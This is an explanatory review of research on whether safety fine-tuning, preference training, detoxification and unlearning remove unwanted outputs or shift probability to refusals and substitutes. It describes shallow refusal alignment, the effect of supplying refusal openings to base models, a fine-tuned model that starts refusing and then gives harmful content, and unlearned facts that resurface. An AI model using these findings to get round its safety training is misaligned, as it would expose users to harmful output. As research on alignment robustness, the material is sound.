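# Whether safety fine-tuning suppresses unwanted outputs or redirects them into nearby substitutes

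## How safety training changes the odds of the next word

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, then train it again on far less data so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Safety fine-tuning is part of this second round, and is meant to make the model less likely to give dangerous instructions, insult people, reveal private data or produce other text its developers don't want. It changes the model's probabilities so that words and answers that used to be likely become unlikely.

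Probabilities sum to one, so when training makes one continuation less likely, it must make others more likely. The probability may move to a refusal, a milder word, a paraphrase, an unrelated phrase or the opposite answer. Researchers have measured these shifts in refusal training, detoxification (which lowers the rate of insults and slurs), unlearning (which is meant to remove particular knowledge) and general preference tuning (which favors answers that people rate more highly). A finding about one kind of training need not hold for the others, and no single study settles where the probability goes.

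The pieces of text are tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 of them. At each position in a text the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

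p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and p_i is its probability. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since all tokens share the same denominator, one token's probability cannot change without changing at least one other's.

The program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given all the text before it. "Probability mass" means the share of the total probability assigned to a token or a group of continuations.

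A base model is a model that has gone through only the first round of training. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and researchers can compare an earlier checkpoint with a later one to see which probabilities a stage of training changed.

### What each training method pushes up and down

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to make those answers more likely. For safety, some of the examples are refusals. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that a single training step pushes the example's token up by a large amount and pushes every other token down by a small amount, in proportion to that token's current probability. The upward push shrinks as the example becomes more likely, and answers similar to the example also rise a little. The softmax lowers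 unwanted tokens without developers having to list them, a point that *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes about this kind of training in general.

Refusals tend to open in similar ways, so much of this training affects the first few tokens of the reply. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) shows how much the opening can affect the rest. The researchers placed a special marker at the start of every refusal in the training data and a different marker at the start of every other answer. After fine-tuning, a reply that began with the refusal marker was very likely to continue as a refusal.

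Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref a frozen earlier copy, σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that sets how strongly the frozen copy counts. Only the gap between the two answers enters the formula. A DPO step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, but the loss can improve while both fall, so long as the rejected answer falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answer "likelihood displacement".

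Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model has produced. A second network trained on human comparisons scores them, or an ordinary program does if the result can be checked. Training then makes answers with good scores more probable and those with bad scores less probable. When the method relies on human feedback, it usually also penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

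Training that only lowers the probability of bad outputs can still improve a model's answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics by penalising wrong answers and never rewarding right ones. Its first-attempt accuracy on a standard test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, within a point of the usual methods. The freed probability went to candidates that were already fairly likely, and in mathematics many of those were correct. In safety training, the likely alternatives to a harmful answer may also be unacceptable.

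Unlearning by gradient ascent trains a model only to make unwanted text less likely. Developers flip the sign of the ordinary training loss on that text, which leaves open what the model should produce instead. Training also has no natural stopping point, because the objective is unbounded, and the model can end up producing nonsense for every input, as the unlearning benchmark *LUME* (2025) notes. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a milder version, in effect DPO with only the rejected answer, whose updates weaken once an answer has fallen far below its starting probability. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies SFT as purely positive learning, this kind of unlearning as purely negative, and DPO and the common forms of reinforcement learning as mixtures of the two.

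Some unlearning methods do specify which outputs should become more likely in place of the target. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes one that lowers the target token's probability while raising that of its closest alternative, and another that compares the model's distribution with a copy that has the target token removed. Rejection fine-tuning, also in the survey, trains the model to answer with a fixed phrase such as "I don't know". All three make the target less likely but differ in what they make more likely, so measuring the target alone cannot distinguish them.

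"Suppress or redirect" is therefore a slightly misleading way to put the question, because every method here makes some outputs less likely and so makes others more likely. Methods can differ in which outputs become more likely, and researchers can measure this.

### One fall, three destinations

In an invented example, a model gives a disfavoured word a probability of 0.50 at some point in a sentence. Two near-synonyms have 0.10 and 0.05, all other words together have 0.35, and the opening of a refusal has almost nothing. Safety training then lowers the disfavoured word's probability to 0.10. The 0.40 it loses must go elsewhere, and there are at least three quite different possible outcomes.

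| | Before | Proportional renormalisation | Redirection | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disfavoured word | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First near-synonym | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Second near-synonym | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| All other words | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Refusal opening | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.80 |

Proportional renormalisation is the baseline. One token goes down and every other token grows by the same factor, so that the total returns to one. If t is the token that falls, and primes mark the values after training, each other token i ends at

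p_i' = p_i (1 − p_t') / (1 − p_t)

In the example the factor is 0.90/0.50, or 1.8. The formula generalises a result in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which covers the limiting case where the target's probability falls to zero and that of a synonym s rises to p_s/(1 − p_t). Zhai, Shao and colleagues warn that if the target has a strong synonym, the synonym gets the largest share of the freed probability, so the model still expresses the same idea without the target word.

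A rise in the probability of synonyms is evidence of redirection only if it exceeds the baseline rise. In the baseline column, where there is no tendency toward synonyms, the first near-synonym rises by 80%, from 0.10 to 0.18, and every unrelated word also rises by 80%. In the redirection column, the two synonyms have a combined probability of 0.55, which is 0.28 above the 0.27 that the formula gives, and the other words are together 0.28 below their expected 0.63.

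The outcomes differ more clearly in the combined probability of the disfavoured word and its synonyms, which starts at 0.65. It falls to 0.37 under proportional renormalisation and to 0.13 under refusal. Under redirection it stays at 0.65, so the model is as likely as before to express the same meaning, even though the word itself has lost four-fifths of its probability.

The refusal column has a peculiarity of its own. Every entry except the refusal is one-fifth of its former size, so if one sets the refusals aside, the disfavoured word again holds half of what remains. The training has put something in front of the old distribution without rearranging it. (Real SFT would not be quite so tidy, since its downward pushes fall hardest on the likeliest tokens.)

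Lowering only the disfavoured word's logit, by about 2.2, produces the baseline column. Raising only the refusal opening's logit produces the refusal column. The redirection column requires changing more than one logit. Relative to the other words, the disfavoured word's logit must fall by about 1.6 while the synonyms' logits rise by about 1.4 and 1.1.

The baseline therefore assumes that the differences between the other tokens' logits stay fixed. Zhai and colleagues state this assumption openly, but it fails in actual training. Zhu and colleagues show in a derivation that penalising one token raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. The logit of a synonym at 0.10 rises twice as much as that of a synonym at 0.05, and a rare word's logit barely rises. Applying this rule in many tiny steps to the invented example, with the 0.35 spread over thousands of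 rare words, brings the synonyms to roughly 0.25 and 0.10 by the time the disfavoured word falls to 0.10. The baseline gives 0.18 and 0.09. The synonyms gain more than their proportional share, although the calculation does not use their meaning. Ren and Sutherland call the concentration of freed probability on already likely continuations the "squeezing effect".

An excess over the baseline shows that something other than plain rescaling has happened, but not that similarity of meaning caused it. The effect of similarity is hard to separate from that of initial likelihood, because likely continuations are often close in meaning to the suppressed text. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that two common unlearning methods at first raised the probability of high-likelihood responses, which were typically close in meaning to the text being suppressed. The cleanest test would compare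 a synonym with an unrelated word that started out equally likely.

The one-step arithmetic is a good guide to the effect of a penalty in isolation but a weaker guide to the behavior of a finished chat model, for two reasons. First, training adjusts the network's internal weights, not the logits directly. Because all tokens share those weights, penalizing one token can also lower the logits of similar tokens, which would leave synonyms below the baseline. Second, long training with a mixed loss may behave differently from a single step. Wang and colleagues checked at successive checkpoints whether each half of the DPO loss was moving the model toward the answers it would eventually give. On prompts like those in the training data, most of that movement came from the half that raises the probability of preferred answers, with no clear contribution from the half that lowers the probability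 of rejected ones.

### Choices of measurement that can mislead

Even with the right baseline, a researcher has to decide which tokens count as "the word", because most vocabularies contain several tokens for the same word that differ by a capital letter or a leading space. DPO provides an example.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman et al., 2021) described the general problem that different strings for one concept compete for a finite amount of probability, even when they differ only in capitalisation. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt at a time. The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. The tokens that rose most included "yes" and versions of both spellings with a space in front, so tracking only "Yes" would have wrongly suggested that the model had become much less likely to agree.

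The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that express a concept, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) does to measure this competition. The sum depends on which strings are included, though, and with a broad list of synonyms, a concept's total probability can stay the same even when one word's probability falls. Leading spaces in tokens cause a subtler error. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that the usual way of computing word probabilities can make them sum to more than one. A token that spells a whole word may also begin a longer word, as "kill" begins "killjoy", and the usual method counts the probability of both toward the shorter word.

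Single tokens are also a poor proxy for sentences. A twenty-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 0.12, so small changes per token compound into large changes in the probability of an answer. The first token may also be a weak clue to what follows. Studies often use "I" as a sign that a refusal is starting, but "I" also opens "I can explain". A word that disappears at one position can reappear three words later, or a paraphrase can express the same content without sharing any tokens with the original.

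Scoring a text is different from letting the model write one. In scoring, the researcher supplies a fixed text and measures the probability the model gives each token, given the text's own preceding words. This is called teacher forcing. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) uses it to test whether a model could still reproduce a passage exactly. The middle of an answer can get a high probability this way even if the model would never begin that answer on its own. A model that gives one exact wording a low probability may also still write a fluent paraphrase of it.

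Multiple-choice tests are an extreme form of scoring because the researcher usually reads only the probabilities of the answer letters. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that Llama2-7b-Chat's most likely first token differed from the answer in its written reply 51.4% of the time. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that first-token scores were especially unreliable on sensitive topics, the topics that matter for safety.

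In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same questions about hazardous subjects in multiple-choice and free-writing form. For the multiple-choice form, they took the most likely next token from the whole vocabulary and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused in this form, even on questions it refused most of the time in free writing, and it got those questions right about as often as ones it never refused. Disabling ten of the internal components that promote the answer letter raised the probability of a refusal opening from under 0.01 to about 0.05. This increase was small, but disabling random components did not match it. A letter score therefore reflects something of what a model knows but very little about whether it would refuse, and in the invented example it could miss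 the entire 0.80.

Prompt format complicates comparisons between chat models and base models. Chat models receive their input in a template, with markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Base models may never have learned what these markers mean. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. Giving the base model plain prompts and the chat model templated ones avoids this, but then differences between their outputs could come from the format as well as the training.

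In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) measured the effects of fine-tuning and the chat template separately for disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Across eight pairs of models, prompts that invited the model to describe itself drew a disclaimer 12% of the time from base models, 36% from fine-tuned models without the template, and 53% from the same fine-tuned models with it. The template accounted for 17 of the 41 points between 12% and 53%, so comparing only those two figures would have overstated the effect of training.

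*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) handles the problem by running both base and fine-tuned models in both formats. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a study of deference to other people's suggestions, also ran every checkpoint in both formats and found that neither created or removed the behaviour. But labelling the speakers was enough to change whom one base model deferred to most, so it is worth testing both formats each time.

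There are three competing accounts of where probability goes when safety training penalises certain words. On the gating account, training adds a refusal that blocks the unwanted content, which the model still represents internally. On the substitution account, the probability goes mainly to substitutes close in meaning, such as a milder word or a paraphrase. On the prior-likelihood account, it goes to whatever was already likely, whether a paraphrase, an irrelevant phrase or the opposite answer.

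## The case that safety training adds a refusal and leaves the content where it was

On the gating account, safety training makes a model very likely to open its reply to a harmful request with one of a few refusal phrases, and changes little else. The model would still rank the words of a harmful answer much as it did after pretraining, but it would almost never begin one. Researchers usually test this by comparing a base model with the "aligned" chat model that developers fine-tuned from it.

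Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give the account its sharpest form. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer, with first token h₁ and remainder h_{>1}. The probability of the answer is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h_{>1} | x, h₁)

The probability of a whole answer is the probability that the model starts it multiplied by the probability that it gives the rest once started. Training can bring this product to zero by bringing the first factor to zero. In the extreme case, the model never starts the answer but would be certain to complete it if it did. A researcher who measured only the probability of the whole answer would see complete suppression, although the distribution over the content had not changed. Qi and colleagues call alignment "shallow" when it mainly changes the distribution over the first few tokens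 of the reply.

### A few openings carry the refusal

Aligned models open their refusals in very few ways. Qi and colleagues tested two aligned models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, directly measured the probability of such refusal openings. For each of 48 harmful coding requests, they added up the probabilities of 22 complete openings. The total was between 0.52 and 0.92 in the five aligned models they tested, and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The remaining probability includes refusals worded differently, so it is not all compliance.

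Base models can already continue a refusal once it has begun. Qi and colleagues gave two base models the same 330 instructions, supplied the first words of a refusal, and had GPT-4 judge whether the finished reply was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
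| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

With no opening supplied, the aligned versions gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time. Supplying a five-word opening therefore brings a base model close to its aligned version on this test. Pretraining text contains many refusals, and people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked. So safety training could work by making such openings more likely and changing nothing else. The table is also consistent with training that changes the content too, and telling the two apart requires comparing the base and aligned models at later positions in the reply.

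### Where the aligned model's tokens rank in the base model

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for this comparison. The aligned model first answers a request, choosing its most likely token at each step. At each position in that answer, the researchers give the base model the request and the answer so far, then check where the aligned model's next token ranks among the base model's predictions. They call the position "unshifted" if the token is the base model's first choice, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

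Across 1,000 instructions, 77.7% of token positions were unshifted between Llama-2-7b and its chat version, and another 14.5% were marginal. The shifted share was below 8% in this pair and in two others. Shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Here", or part of refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Factual words were mostly at unshifted positions, including "Chihuahua" and the figures for the breed's weight and length in one answer. The two models also became more alike as answers continued. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

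These figures fit the gating account but support it less than they appear to. The models were trained on general instructions, only some of them about safety, and training unrelated to safety gives similar proportions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same three categories to models trained on mathematical and procedural reasoning, and found that 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted after supervised fine-tuning. A small share of shifted positions therefore seems to be common in fine-tuning, and is weak evidence of what safety training in particular does.

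The method also depends on how strongly the base model favored one token. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) compared base and aligned models from three families and found that over 80% of shifted positions were ones where the base model gave no token a probability of 0.5 or more, though these made up only 11% of all positions. Fine-tuning seldom displaced a token that the base model strongly favored. But where many tokens have similar probabilities, a small change can move one of them several ranks, so some shifted positions may reflect only small changes.

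More seriously, the categories can hide the substitution that the rival account predicts. In the redirection column of the invented example, the first near-synonym replaces the disfavoured word as the most likely token. The base model ranked that synonym second, so Lin and colleagues' method would class the position as marginal, and anyone who counted only shifted positions would miss it. Large changes among high-ranking tokens do occur in reinforcement learning for reasoning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that, at the positions where this training changed the distribution most, over 80% of the trained model's first choices were already among the base model's top three.

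Finally, the method compares the two models on the aligned model's own answers. If the answer is a refusal, agreement at later positions shows only that both models would continue the refusal in the same way, not how either model ranks the words of the answer that the refusal replaced.

### Divergence along a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues dealt with this last problem by using harmful answers as the text. They had another model write an answer to each of the 330 instructions, and then had the base and aligned models score it token by token. At each position k they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

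D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, h_{<k}) log [ π_aligned(v | x, h_{<k}) / π_base(v | x, h_{<k}) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and h_{<k} is the part of the harmful answer before position k. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. It is large when the aligned model gives a high probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the base model.

In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. This is the strongest output-based evidence for the gating account, because it compares the models' predictions within the harmful content. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B on the same instructions. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

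Whether 0.5 counts as "hardly changed" depends on which changes the measure is sensitive to. If the refusal opening in the invented example starts at 0.001, moving to the refusal column gives a divergence of about 5.0 (using natural logarithms), nearly all of it from one token whose probability rises 800-fold. Moving to the redirection column gives only about 0.56, although the disfavoured word falls just as far. Proportional renormalisation gives about 0.37.

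KL divergence is therefore much more sensitive to a new refusal than to a shift in probability between words that were already likely. Its steep fall over the course of the answer is good evidence that refusals account for most of the *measured* change. But an average of 0.5 at later positions is consistent with a fair amount of substitution, and it doesn't show which words became more likely. The same average could come from small formatting changes at every position or from large changes at a few.

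*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) offers some support for the gating account from a different kind of training. The researchers trained a small chat model on a larger model's reasoning about safety, then sorted its responses into safe and unsafe. On average, token probabilities had changed less from the starting model's on the unsafe responses than on the safe ones. The researchers conclude that unsafe responses come from what the starting model had already learned. This fits the view that training adds safe responses and leaves the old ones in place. But the starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show how far the unsafe responses had moved since pretraining.

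### Why the change gathers at the start

The training data partly explains this. As Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example refusals refuse at once, because it would be unnatural to write half of a harmful answer and then decline. Supervised fine-tuning therefore has almost no examples that start inside harmful content. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores only answers the model produces. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful answers to penalize, so its predictions for the later tokens of those answers stay as they were.

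Bach and colleagues add an explanation based on gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. The training loss is a sum of one term per token. In their analysis, early tokens get a stronger signal because they depend on less preceding text, while the signal for a later token is diluted as it passes through more context. Early tokens are also context for every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a token near the end contributes only to its own term. This argument applies to all training on next-token prediction, whatever the text is about.

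Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, look instead at what the base model can already do. "Autoregressive consistency" is their name for a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it has begun. Suppose that after some position t_c the base model gives every next token of a training answer a probability above 1 − ε. Training then has little left to teach at those positions. For supervised fine-tuning on an answer of length T, Lyu and colleagues prove that the later positions together contribute to the gradient at most

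(T − t_c) · C√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

where C limits how quickly the logits can change with the weights. The bound goes to zero as ε does. They extend the result to many training steps, provided the steps are small enough.

The same reasoning applies to DPO, where the training pair includes the harmful answer itself. Once the rejected answer has begun, the base model gives each next token a high probability, so the gradient at those positions is also small. DPO therefore mainly lowers the probability of the answer's opening tokens, even though it trains on the whole answer.

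The measurements support the direction of the predicted effect better than its size. Lyu and colleagues used two base models to score 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. As they had predicted, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but it levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a soft version of their assumption and note that 0.5 is high for one exact token, since ordinary language allows many wordings. But it is still far from certainty. At ε = 0.5, their limit on how strongly the probabilities respond to the logits is no tighter than one that holds for any distribution, so the theorem adds no guarantee at the measured values.

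A weaker version of the effect remains. In supervised fine-tuning, the upward push on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. A token with probability 0.5 therefore gets about half the push of a refusal opening whose probability starts near zero. A push half as large at each later token would help explain a shallow change, but the explanation probably also needs the gap in the training data.

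The same pattern appears outside refusals. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split responses to mathematics problems into an opening and a continuation, much as Qi and colleagues split harmful answers. After reinforcement learning, the model diverged most from the base model within the first two tokens and only slightly afterwards. In Olmo-3-7B, training raised the probability of one opening (a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay") from 0.14 to 0.65. Supplying that opening to the base model raised its accuracy on a standard test from 42% to 78%, slightly above the trained model's 75%.

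They also showed that an opening gets its effect from the text a model was trained on. They repeated a late stage of pretraining with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout the data. Replies that opened with "Chicken" then solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% without the edit. This makes it easier to believe that "I cannot" is also a cue that pretraining has tied to a certain kind of continuation. In a smaller case study on safety, different openings led to different patterns of refusal and compliance.

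A sharply peaked first-token distribution does not by itself show that a model has had safety training. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that this distribution was fairly even in a base model and extremely concentrated after instruction tuning, on problems that did not call for a refusal.

### Which tokens gain and which lose

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured which tokens become more likely after alignment. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions, then computed token probabilities at each position in its safe responses, using both that model and its base model. For every token in the vocabulary, they averaged the difference between the aligned model's probability and the base model's across positions. The ten tokens with the largest gains were "I", "'m", the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot",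 "but" and "assistant". Most are recognisably parts of a refusal, and none is a milder word for something harmful.

The researchers then raised the logits of the top 50 tokens by 5 at every step while Qwen2.5-7B wrote its replies, which multiplied each token's odds against the rest of the vocabulary by about 150. The share of harmful replies to harmful prompts fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When 50 random tokens got the same boost, it was 35.0%. The result confirms that the top tokens matter, but such a strong push at every step may also produce text that is harmless because it has very little content.

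The list is limited evidence about where probability goes, for two reasons. It comes from the aligned model's own safe responses, so words that belong to refusals were bound to rank high. It also ranks tokens by the raw difference in probability, which favors common ones. A rare word could become ten times as likely as before without coming near the top.

Bach and colleagues also examined the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. The most frequent were an end-of-text marker, line breaks, brackets, quotation marks and a few ordinary words such as "Why" and "All", rather than the harmful words they expected to lose probability if the change were purely local. They conclude that safety training changes preferences across the whole vocabulary.

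Bach and colleagues selected tokens by the difference between the two models' logits, and a recurring set of formatting tokens came out at the top. A pure gate would lower all the non-refusal tokens in proportion, as in the refusal column of the invented example, so they would have tied on this measure. Some tokens therefore lost more than their proportional share, which is awkward for the strict version of the gating account.

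Safety training did not necessarily cause these differences. A chat model also learns when to stop, how to lay out an answer and how to speak as an assistant, all of which changes line breaks and quotation marks. The comparison also paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the chat model from Llama 3, a slightly different release, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with fine-tuning.

*EOPSA* (2026) gives an idea of how large this stylistic part can be. It compared a model in safety training with the "teacher" distribution the model was learning to match. Tokens that mattered for safety were 29.0% of the tokens on which the two diverged, and they accounted for 48.3% of the total divergence. The other 71.0% of the diverging tokens were function words and other matters of style, so about half of the divergence had no clear connection with safety, even though the training was aimed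 at it.

### Deeper training and ordinary text

The change is shallow because of how developers usually train models, and different training data can make it deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time the model learned to refuse at once, and otherwise the training text began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before switching to the refusal. The researchers also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its other behavior. Afterwards, the model diverged from the base model much more than before at later positions in harmful answers, while its scores on general tests barely changed.

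Lyu and colleagues' argument predicts this result. A base model is very unlikely to refuse in the middle of a harmful answer, so training has a great deal to correct at those positions. Some newer methods also set targets beyond the opening. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards reasoning models for assessing a harmful request in their reasoning and for giving safe advice along with the refusal, so opening with a refusal would not by itself earn the full reward.

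Deeper training counts against the claim that safety training *must* be shallow, but not necessarily against gating. Qi and colleagues' new examples still have refusals as their targets, so the training may have made a refusal available at a hundred positions instead of one. The words of the harmful answer could keep their old probabilities relative to one another. KL divergence can't distinguish this from a real change in the content, and Qi and colleagues warn that it doesn't show whether a model has moved in a safer direction. A better test would remove the refusal tokens from both distributions at each position, rescale the remaining probabilities and compare the results. That would still test only the outputs, and other methods are needed to find out whether a model still represents the content internally.

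The account also applies only to models that reliably refuse, and many aligned models don't. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the wording of safety examples affects refusals, reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. The five models that Tian and colleagues tested gave refusal openings a total probability of at least 0.52 on one set of coding requests, but on three other sets they engaged with the harmful request 52% of the time on average. Even when a model has learned to refuse, whether it does so depends a good deal on how the request looks.

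A refusal opening also doesn't always lead to a refusal. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on data that damaged its safety behavior. For 32 requests, the model still gave a refusal opening a probability above 0.9, but in 22 of those cases it began to refuse and then produced harmful content. The gating account relies heavily on base models' tendency to continue a refusal once it has begun, and fine-tuning can evidently remove that tendency even when the model still opens with a refusal.

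The largest gap in the evidence concerns requests that don't call for a refusal. The measurements that most directly support gating use harmful prompts, on models trained with refusals as the target outputs. When someone asks for a story with an angry character or a summary of a hostile letter, the aligned model usually answers, perhaps without a slur or blunt word that the base model would have used. The probability taken from that word can't move to the opening of a refusal, because the model is mid-sentence and has to put some other word there.

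## The case that penalised words give way to close substitutes

The substitution account is most plausible in the middle of a sentence, where a refusal can't replace a penalised word. If the account is right, the reader gets much the same content in different words.

The best evidence comes from detoxification, where researchers have published lists of the words a model is likely to produce before and after training, and from unlearning, where they have measured whole answers.

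### What took the place of a swear word

The clearest word lists come from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used GPT-2 medium, a small base model from 2019 that had never learned to refuse anything. They prompted it with sentences from Wikipedia and collected two continuations of each, one generated normally by choosing the most likely token at each step and the other generated while they steered the model toward toxic language. This produced 24,576 pairs for DPO, with the normal continuation as the preferred answer. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

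An automated scorer rated the model's responses to 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic text. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 before training to 0.208 after it, and the model still predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before.

Lee and colleagues also listed the five most likely next words, in order, for three prompts that had originally made GPT-2 swear. (Hyphens stand in for some letters.)

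| Prompt | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| "Holy" | sh-t, crap, cow, hell, f-ck | cow, crap, Grail, sh-t, smokes |
| "You are such a piece of" | sh-t, work, trash, garbage, a-- | work, art, sh-t, trash, cake |
| "So I'm starting to think she's full of" | sh-t, it, crap, herself, something | it, herself, sh-t, surprises, crap |

The euphemisms "Holy cow" and "full of it" did best, and both mean the same as the vulgar phrases they replace. Milder synonyms did worse. "Crap" stayed second after "Holy" but fell from third to fifth after "full of", while "trash" slipped one place and "garbage" dropped off the list. Most of the other gainers change the meaning, as in "Holy Grail", "piece of art" and "full of surprises", though "full of herself" is still a criticism of a different kind.

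It is hard to tell from the list alone whether "work" is a substitute. "A piece of work" is a mild insult, which would make it one, but the trained model continued the sentence as a compliment from a long-standing fan of someone's work. After "Holy", however, the meaning stayed the same, and both versions of the model praised a book.

The table gives ranks but no probabilities, so it doesn't show how much the swear word's probability fell. The word is still third or fourth on all three lists, and random sampling would produce it from time to time.

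Ranks do provide a test of proportional renormalisation, which would leave the other words in their original order. With the swear word removed, the list for "Holy" should begin "crap, cow, hell", but it begins "cow, crap, Grail". After "piece of", "art" overtook "trash", and after "full of", "herself" overtook "crap". The order therefore changed on all three prompts, contrary to proportional renormalisation, and nearly every change moved a clean word past a coarse one.

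There was redirection, but it didn't favour the words nearest in meaning. "Crap" was closer in meaning to the swear word than "cow" was, and more likely before training, yet training favoured "cow". This is probably because the rejected continuations contained a range of coarse language, so DPO penalised coarse language in general, including the closest synonyms. A successful substitute had to be close enough in meaning to fit the sentence and clean enough to avoid the penalty.

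The preferred answers were ordinary continuations of encyclopedia text, so they are unlikely to have taught GPT-2 these replacements. Lee and colleagues also got similar lists without preference training. They subtracted from the original model's internal activity a single component that promotes swear words, and the most likely words for the three prompts became "Cow", "work" and "it". GPT-2 seems to have already ranked these words next after the coarse ones, so they came first once anything made coarse language as a group less likely.

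All this rests on three prompts, which the researchers picked as illustrations, and on one small and old model.

### Paraphrases that survive unlearning

The unlearning studies cover many more examples. Most of these studies use TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on the whole set and then try to make it forget some of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have read about them anywhere else. Researchers can therefore train a second copy without the forgotten authors and see how a model answers when it has never learned about them.

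*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* used negative preference optimization (NPO), a milder relative of gradient ascent, to make Llama 3.2 1B forget a tenth of the authors it had learned about. One question asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in, and the original answer was that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the measured probability of that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a score for overlap with its wording fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Both measurements suggest that the model had forgotten the fact, but it still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

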